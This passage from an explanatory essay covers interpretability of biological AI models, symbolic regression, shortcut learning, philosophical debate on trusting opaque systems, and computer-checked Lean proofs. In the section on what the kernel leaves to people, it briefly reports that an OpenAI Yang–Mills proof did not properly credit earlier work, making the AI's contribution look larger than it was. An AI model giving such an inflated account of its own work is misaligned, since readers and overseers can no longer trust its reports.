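Evo 2 is a DNA model from the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* reports that the model represents boundaries between coding and non-coding stretches of genes, sites where proteins attach to DNA, and prophages, which are viral genomes inserted into bacterial ones. Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, helped find these patterns with a type of autoencoder that keeps only the strongest activations and sets the rest to zero.

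*LAMBDA*, a later paper by other researchers, tested the prophage feature on more genomes. The feature picked out prophages cleanly in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or responded to the wrong regions. It scored 0.636 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while an ordinary classifier built on Evo 2 scored 0.680. The label "prophage" is therefore roughly right, but a biologist could not assume that every activation marks a virus.

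*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which examines a model of protein structure, notes that autoencoders tend to do worse than simple classifiers trained to detect a known property. However, autoencoders can find patterns nobody thought to look for. Because a language model can write a plausible label for almost any pattern, the researchers derive a falsifiable prediction from each label. For example, a feature labelled "zinc-binding site" should respond to zinc-binding proteins that were not used to write the label.

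Laboratory measurements are a harder test than database labels. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* used experiments in which biologists made many mutations in a protein and measured the effects. The more positions at which a mutation silenced a feature, the more function the protein lost. The researchers found the features without using these measurements, so the agreement is good evidence that the features correspond to something real.

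Hou, Liu and Shen (2025), in *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, instead used measurements to choose features. From 40,960 features in a larger version of ESM-2, they selected 1,404 that helped to predict how mutations affect a protein's stability. On proteins set aside for testing, the predictions had a median correlation of 0.61 with the measurements, compared with 0.43 for ESM-2 alone across the whole dataset. Some of that gain is unsurprising because ESM-2 was not trained on stability data. Hou and colleagues suggest using the features to design more stable proteins, but they tested this only by computer. Similarly, *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* identifies amino acids that might help small antibody fragments withstand heat, but these are still only candidates.

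### From features to a blood test

In a case from January 2026, a model's features led to a hypothesis that researchers then tested on new patients. Pleiades, a seven-billion-parameter model from the company Prima Mente, analyzes fragments of DNA that cells release into the blood. Prima Mente had used it to build a classifier for Alzheimer's disease, with samples from 81 people, about half of whom had the disease. *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how Goodfire looked for the basis of the classifier's decisions. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine tracked the length of the DNA fragments. This was unexpected because earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation, a chemical marking of DNA, and not to fragment length.

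Goodfire then built a much simpler classifier from 11 measurements of fragment length, chosen from 2,478 candidates, and tested it on 25 people from a separate study. It built others from different measurements for comparison. The scores below are the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen patient above a randomly chosen person without the disease, so guessing would score 0.5:

| Measurements used | Score | 95% confidence interval |
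|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Types of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

Fragment length probably carries some information about who has Alzheimer's, because the interval for its score excludes 0.5. Goodfire says that fragment length generalises better than the other two kinds of measurement, but the intervals overlap so much that data from 25 people can't settle this. The final classifier scored 0.51 on Parkinson's disease data, so it does not seem to detect brain disease in general.

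### Replacing the network with a formula

Goodfire's simple classifier is a weighted sum, which its designers chose in advance. Symbolic regression searches for the form of a formula as well as the numbers in it. A program combines variables and constants with operations such as multiplication and division, keeps the formulas that fit the data best, alters them, and repeats this many times.

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, used it to recover Newton's law of gravitation from 30 years of data on the movements of the Sun, planets and large moons. Searching for a formula directly in the orbital data would have taken far too long, so they worked in two stages:

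1. They trained a neural network to predict how the bodies move. One part of the network calculates the force between any two bodies, and each body has an adjustable number that acts as its mass.
2. They isolated the part that calculates the force and searched for a formula that gives the same output.

The search found a formula equivalent to Newton's, in which m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between the bodies and G is a constant:

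**F = Gm₁m₂ / r²**

The method also recovered the masses, which nobody had given to the network.

A longer formula can almost always fit the data a little better, if only by fitting the noise. Programs therefore weigh accuracy against length. One common rule scores each formula by how much it reduces the error for each symbol it adds:

**score = ln(previous error / new error) / extra symbols**

With invented errors, and counting every variable, constant and operation as a symbol, a search for the law of gravitation might give:

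| Formula | Symbols | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gm₁m₂ | 5 | 0.5 | none |
| Gm₁m₂ / r | 7 | 0.2 | 0.46 |
| Gm₁m₂ / r² | 9 | 0.001 | 2.65 |
| Gm₁m₂ / r² + c | 11 | 0.00098 | 0.01 |

The third formula wins easily. The last one is slightly more accurate, but the improvement is too small to justify the extra constant.

A preference for short formulas can also hide real effects. Mercury's orbit turns about 43 arcseconds (roughly a hundredth of a degree) more per century than Newton's law predicts. Einstein's theory of gravity explains the difference, but a program could easily treat such a small difference as noise.

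These searches also depend on what people build into them. Lemos and colleagues assumed Newton's second and third laws of motion, and that the force does not depend on where the two bodies are in space or how the pair is oriented, which left only the force law to find. Khoo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Celestial Machine Learning*, recovered the elliptical orbit of Mars from tables that Kepler published in 1627. In some of their experiments, they first transformed the angles in the data or restricted the kinds of formula the program could try. *Rediscovering the Lunar Equation of the Centre with AI Feynman* (2025) built physical knowledge into a search for a formula about the Moon's motion. Such assumptions are sensible when the evidence for them is strong, but the resulting formula can't count as new evidence for them.

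A formula may also predict well without identifying the right quantities. *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) points out that an earlier program, Sir Isaac, learned how a body moves under gravity but determined a hidden variable only up to a power. Its predictions would have been the same whether the hidden variable was a quantity or, for example, its square.

In all of these cases, the researchers already knew the answer and could recognise it. Before accepting a new law, they would need to check that it correctly predicts something outside the data used to find it. If nobody had heard of Newton's law, astronomers could test the formula found from planetary data by predicting a comet's path with it.

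### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a pattern that gives the right answers in the training data for the wrong reason. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, studied models that appeared to detect COVID-19 accurately in chest X-rays. The training images of people with COVID-19 mostly came from different hospitals than those of people without it. Hospitals mark their X-rays differently, for instance in the style and position of the letter that shows which side is left, so a model could score well by recognising the hospital. Attribution showed that the models did rely on such markings, as well as on other features unrelated to disease. Their accuracy also fell when they were tested on X-rays from new hospitals.

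DeGrave and colleagues show that testing a model at other hospitals isn't enough to expose every shortcut, because some shortcuts work there too. For example, staff in many hospitals use portable machines to X-ray patients who are too ill to leave their beds. A model that recognised these images would seem to detect severe disease in any of those hospitals.

The same doubt applies to the blood test for Alzheimer's. Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length could reflect how researchers collected the data instead of the disease. For example, patients' blood might usually wait longer in the clinic than other people's, which could change the fragments. The test on a separate group makes a quirk of one clinic a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out a difference that both studies shared. Researchers could check by handling every sample the same way and seeing whether the difference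 in length remains.

The X-ray study also shows why an accurate account of a model is not yet evidence about nature. The attributions correctly showed that the models used the markings, but the markings have nothing to do with COVID-19. Attribution was very useful as a reason to distrust the models, but it is much harder to use as a reason to trust one. If the attributions had pointed to the lungs, doctors would still have needed to know whether the pattern there was a sign of COVID-19 or of some other illness.

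Even a model that avoids shortcuts can learn only which things occur together. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, switched off features inside two models of gene activity, recorded how other features responded, and compared the results with experiments in which biologists had reduced the activity of genes in living cells. The direction of the effect agreed 56.4% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Kendiukhov concludes that the models have learned which genes tend to be active together, not which genes control which.

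The heart failure model could have the same limitation. Its prediction might depend heavily on protein Q even if the protein does no harm. A doctor identifying patients at risk can use the prediction either way. But a company deciding whether to develop a drug that lowers protein Q needs to know whether the protein helps cause heart failure. It would have to look for that evidence outside the model, in genetic studies or a clinical trial.

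## Is inspectable justification necessary if a system is reliable?

Suppose doctors have used the heart failure model for years and its predictions have been accurate, but nobody can explain how it arrives at a figure such as 0.23. Some philosophers hold that a good record can justify believing such a model. Others argue that the need for inspection depends on how scientists use the answer. Still others argue that even a reliable model can lead people to overestimate how much they understand.

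### Epistemic opacity

Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person who doesn't know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly the steps that bear on whether to believe the result. The process is essentially opaque to a person who could never know them all, given the limits of human minds. Which steps are relevant depends partly on the reader, since one mathematician may need a step in a proof spelled out that another finds trivial. But most computer simulations are essentially opaque to everyone, because they carry out too many steps for any person or team to follow.

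Computers are useful because they are fast, but that speed also prevents people from following their calculations. If justified belief required checking every step, nobody would be justified in believing a simulation. Durán (2025) recounts in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* that Humphreys, rather than accept that conclusion, argued in 2004 that scientists must stop insisting on transparency in computational science.

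### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek (2018) argue in *Grounds for Trust* that a researcher can be justified in believing the result of a reliable simulation without checking every step. Their argument draws on reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that produces mostly true beliefs. The philosopher Alvin Goldman compared such a process to a good espresso machine. A reliable machine that made a good cup today will probably make another tomorrow, but a bad machine that made one by luck may not.

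Ordinary reliabilism doesn't require anyone to show that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek do require this, and they list four sources of evidence:

- **Verification and validation.** Verification tests whether the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements.
- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers build several different models and see whether they agree.
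- **A history of successes and failures.** The methods used to build the simulation have a record from earlier projects.
- **Expert knowledge.** Experts choose the assumptions and judge whether the results are plausible.

Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge weak on its own, although climate scientists have to rely on it because they have little data for validation. Each source of evidence also needs evidence that it is reliable, and Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where this chain ends.

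One of their examples is a pair of epidemic simulations by Ajelli and colleagues. One simulation represented each person in Italy, and the other divided the population into regions and modelled travel between them. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, though the second put the share of people infected 5% to 10% higher. A health ministry could not follow every step of either simulation, and it could not test the predictions directly until the epidemic came. Computational reliabilism allows it to plan around the predicted peak before then. However, both simulations started from the same conditions, so they could agree even if those conditions were wrong.

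High accuracy is not enough to make a system reliable in this sense. Durán discusses a neural network that supposedly identified criminals from photographs of their faces with about 95% accuracy. He denies that the network was reliable, because its accuracy came almost entirely from matching facial features between two sets of photographs, and nothing in it represented what crime is or what causes it.

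### One disastrous error

Humphreys later objected to counting successes because a single error can be serious enough to destroy trust in a system that is almost always right. One example, which Durán discusses, is the Ariane 5 rocket. Its guidance software had worked on the earlier Ariane 4 and in all the tests for Ariane 5. About 37 seconds after launch, the software tried to store the rocket's horizontal velocity as a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The number was too large, and the rocket veered off course and destroyed itself. Someone who only counted successes would barely change their opinion of the software after this one failure, but Humphreys would immediately stop calling it reliable.

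Durán replies by suggesting that researchers find out what kind of error occurred by running the system again under similar conditions. If the same grave error recurs, it is probably systematic, and researchers should look for evidence of reliability that was missing or inappropriate. Ariane 5's engineers, for example, had reused software from Ariane 4 without properly checking that it suited the new rocket's flight path. Durán and Formanek had also warned that a method with a good record in one field may be unreliable in another.

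This explains the disaster well, but only in hindsight, because the flight record could not have shown in advance that horizontal velocity was the difference that mattered. Inspecting the code with formal verification, which checks mathematically what a program does, would have detected the problem.

Computational reliabilism is also harder to apply to AI than to simulations. People can verify a simulation's program against the equations they wrote down, but a neural network learns its own rules from data. A research agent may also fail a reliabilist standard. Ríos-García and colleagues used such a standard when they concluded that an agent's process could not justify its results, since their complaint was that the process handles evidence badly.

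### Hypotheses that someone else tests

The philosopher Eamon Duede argues that trust in the reliability of deep learning cannot be reduced to trust in instruments or experts, so philosophers still have to work out what could justify it. He also argues that opacity often does no harm, because scientists can use a network to find a hypothesis, in what Reichenbach called the context of discovery, and then justify the hypothesis in some other way.

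His argument works well for a theorem about knots. Mathematicians suspected a link between the geometric and algebraic properties of knots, so they trained a network to predict an algebraic property, the signature, from geometric measurements. Its predictions were right about 78% of the time, well above chance, which suggested that the link existed. The mathematicians identified the three measurements that contributed most to the predictions and used them to form a conjecture. A computer search found counterexamples, so they corrected the conjecture and proved the new version.

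The proof makes no use of the network. A reliabilist can therefore accept the theorem even though the network is wrong 22% of the time, and so can someone who insists on understanding a network before relying on it. The mathematicians did inspect the network to find the most important measurements, but they could have found the same three by trying different combinations of inputs, and the proof doesn't depend on how they found them.

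Laboratory tests play the same role for a compound that a network picks out as a possible antibiotic. But the argument does not help when the network's output is itself the conclusion. A doctor who receives the figure 0.23 has to decide on treatment before anyone can know whether this patient will develop heart failure. Duede accepts that opacity is a problem in such cases.

### Illusions of understanding

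Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, are concerned with what happens to scientists who trust AI tools, even when the tools work. They describe three illusions:

- **Explanatory depth.** A scientist whose model predicts something with 97% accuracy believes they understand it better than they do.
- **Exploratory breadth.** Scientists believe they are considering every testable hypothesis, but are considering only those that AI tools can test.
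- **Objectivity.** Scientists believe that a tool has no point of view, or represents all of them, when it reflects its training data and its developers.

Suppose a language model could accurately predict how people would answer survey questions. A reliabilist would accept it in place of human participants, and a cautious researcher could confirm the most interesting findings with real people. Messeri and Crockett would still worry that cheap simulated surveys would narrow the field by crowding out research on questions that a survey cannot answer, even if no one published a false result. Similarly, when online studies became popular in social science, questionnaires became more common than measurements of what people do, because questionnaires are easy to put online.

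The evidence for the first illusion is the most direct. In one experiment, online volunteers who were told that scientists understood a phenomenon reported understanding it better themselves, though they had learned nothing about how it worked. Other studies found that students overestimated their own knowledge after answering test questions with AI assistance. These results make it plausible that scientists using AI would make the same mistake, but most of the experiments did not study scientists at work. The other two illusions are mainly predictions about what will happen as AI tools spread. Messeri and Crockett acknowledge that the tension between prediction and explanation is much older than current AI.

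Inspectable grounds would not necessarily remove these illusions. People prefer simple, quantitative explanations, which can make them feel they understand something even when the explanations are poor. A short formula or a neat list of reasons could therefore increase a scientist's confidence more than it should.

### Computer-checked proofs

Mathematics offers the best case for accepting a result without any person reading its full justification. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. People and AI systems usually write a proof in large steps, and Lean's software fills in the small ones. A small program called the kernel then checks every step of the completed proof against fixed rules of logic. Here is a very short proof in Lean:

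```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The theorem is that if p and q are both true, then q and p are both true. The letter h stands for a proof of "p and q", so h.1 is a proof of p and h.2 is a proof of q. To prove "q and p", the author has to supply a proof of q followed by a proof of p. The kernel confirms that h.2 and h.1 are those proofs, in that order. If h.1 came first, the kernel would reject the proof because it would have a proof of p in place of a proof of q. A long proof may require millions of checks, but each is just as mechanical.

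The proof's author doesn't have to be reliable, because the proof assistant's kernel will reject a faulty step whether it came from a professor or a language model. People have to trust the kernel, but it is small enough for experts to read in full, and other programmers have written independent checkers for the same proofs. This combines inspection with reliability, since people inspect the checker and then rely on it to check proofs.

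Some recent proofs are too long for people to read. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines long, so someone reading one line per second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to finish it. The explanatory note released with the proof is four pages long, according to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026).

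Computer checking can also find mistakes that human readers missed. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. It reported that the work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long, so it is very hard for people to check. Mathematicians declared it complete in the early 1980s, but the part on "quasithin" groups had a serious gap that Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed only in 2004.

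### What the kernel leaves to people

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what people think it means. For example, Lean's main mathematical library defines any number divided by zero as zero, which is convenient for programmers. Lean can therefore prove that 1/x = 0 for some number x, by choosing x = 0. The proof is valid, but a reader who didn't know the convention would misunderstand what it proves.

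The same issue arose over quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists have used the theory for decades without a proof that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof, and a committee of five experts examined it. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computer check settled whether the proof was valid. The hard question for the committee was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests and accepted the result after the proof passed them.

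A much less credible example shows why readers can't skip this step. *New Member* (Washburn, 2025), a July 2025 post to a forum for Lean users, offered a 9,250-line proof of both the existence of Yang–Mills theory and the "mass gap", the claim that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. Washburn described the proof as free of axioms and of "sorry", the word that marks a missing step in Lean. But the theorem uses terms such as "is_pure_su3_ym", whose meaning depends on definitions elsewhere in the files, and the work rests on his own framework, Recognition Science. If a definition is too easy to satisfy, the kernel will accept a proof that has little to do with physics. The mass gap was still an open problem in late November 2026.

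People also have to check which axioms a proof assumes. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Most mathematicians accept Lean's standard axioms, such as the axiom of choice, which allows a proof to pick one element from each of infinitely many sets without giving a rule for choosing them. But an author can add others, even the theorem itself. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, so they are much easier to check than the definitions.

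Experts may still disagree about whether a formal statement faithfully expresses the intended one. In September 2026 OpenAI released a proof that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can become infinite in a finite time if an outside force acts on the fluid. The release included about 230,000 lines of Lean. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports such a dispute about this proof. More computing cannot settle the dispute, because it is about what mathematicians mean.

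The kernel also does not record where the ideas came from. Douglas and colleagues found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that its Yang–Mills construction rests on. The missing credit does not affect whether the theorem is true, but it makes the AI's contribution look larger than it was.

A valid proof may also explain very little. *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, written by a quantum information researcher, describes an OpenAI proof that builds on the researcher's own earlier paper. A reader might check all the calculations in an afternoon and still not know why anyone would have thought of this approach or what else it could prove. Mathematicians often value a proof for ideas they can reuse, so reliable confirmation that a theorem is true gives them only part of what they want. Messeri and Crockett's warning applies here too, since a field could accumulate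 theorems faster than its members understand them.

### Does anyone check?

Making a justification available for inspection achieves little if nobody inspects it. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups had a serious gap for about twenty years, and medical papers still contain major citation errors of the kind Baethge and Jergas counted. Research on how people use information gives little reason to expect readers of AI reports to check more carefully. Messeri and Crockett cite experiments in which people were more likely to trust AI when their workload was high or the task was difficult, which is when they have the least time to check. They also cite studies in which people who searched the internet for explanations mistook access to information for their own knowledge. A link after every sentence could similarly make readers feel that they have seen evidence they never opened.

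Checking a justification also takes time. The Yang–Mills committee needed more than a week, even with a computer to verify the logic. Douglas and colleagues wrote in an earlier statement, dated 3 November, that they were still comparing the proof's definitions with the standard ones. They had finished by 25 November.

Few results will get that much attention. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts at once, about half of them unverified. DeBardeleben notes that an average result took the equivalent of roughly three hours of machine thinking. If an expert could check each unverified manuscript in four hours, which is optimistic, checking them all would take about 36 working weeks.

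DeBardeleben argues that checking claims, rather than producing them, will increasingly limit science. He imagines a search for a material that can survive extreme conditions. AI agents propose 10,000 compositions, simulations reduce these to 40, the laboratory chooses six to make, and the instrument's schedule has room for only two. Generating another 10,000 compositions would not help, because the instrument would still have time for only two.

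DeBardeleben accepts the objection that capable agents will also make checking easier, but only for checks that consist of reasoning. Other checks need a new measurement, and an institution still has to take responsibility for acting on the result. This argument is about the future and is not a measurement of how scientists spend their time now. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar contrast between fields. Checking a candidate solution takes almost no effort in mathematics and program search, while each test in biomedicine is slow, expensive and only partly informative. The argument is therefore much stronger for a claim about protein Q than for a theorem, although people still have to check the statement of a theorem.

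Reliability might seem to offer a way out, since a laboratory that trusts its agent needn't check every claim. But someone has to establish that the agent is reliable, and this requires checking too. Suppose a laboratory checks a random sample of n claims and finds no errors. If the agent's true error rate were r, the chance of such a clean sample would be:

**(1 − r)ⁿ**

To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%, the laboratory must check 59 claims without finding an error. For an error rate below 1% it needs 299, and for one below 0.01% it needs about 30,000. The results apply only to similar claims from the same version of the agent, so the laboratory has to start again when it changes the model or moves to a new subject.

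A laboratory can therefore show with fairly little testing that an agent is usually right, and then accept its routine claims without inspecting the grounds for each one. Ruling out rare, disastrous errors in this way would take too much testing. If a wrong claim about protein Q could lead to a harmful drug trial, the laboratory needs to inspect the evidence for that claim, however good the agent's record is.
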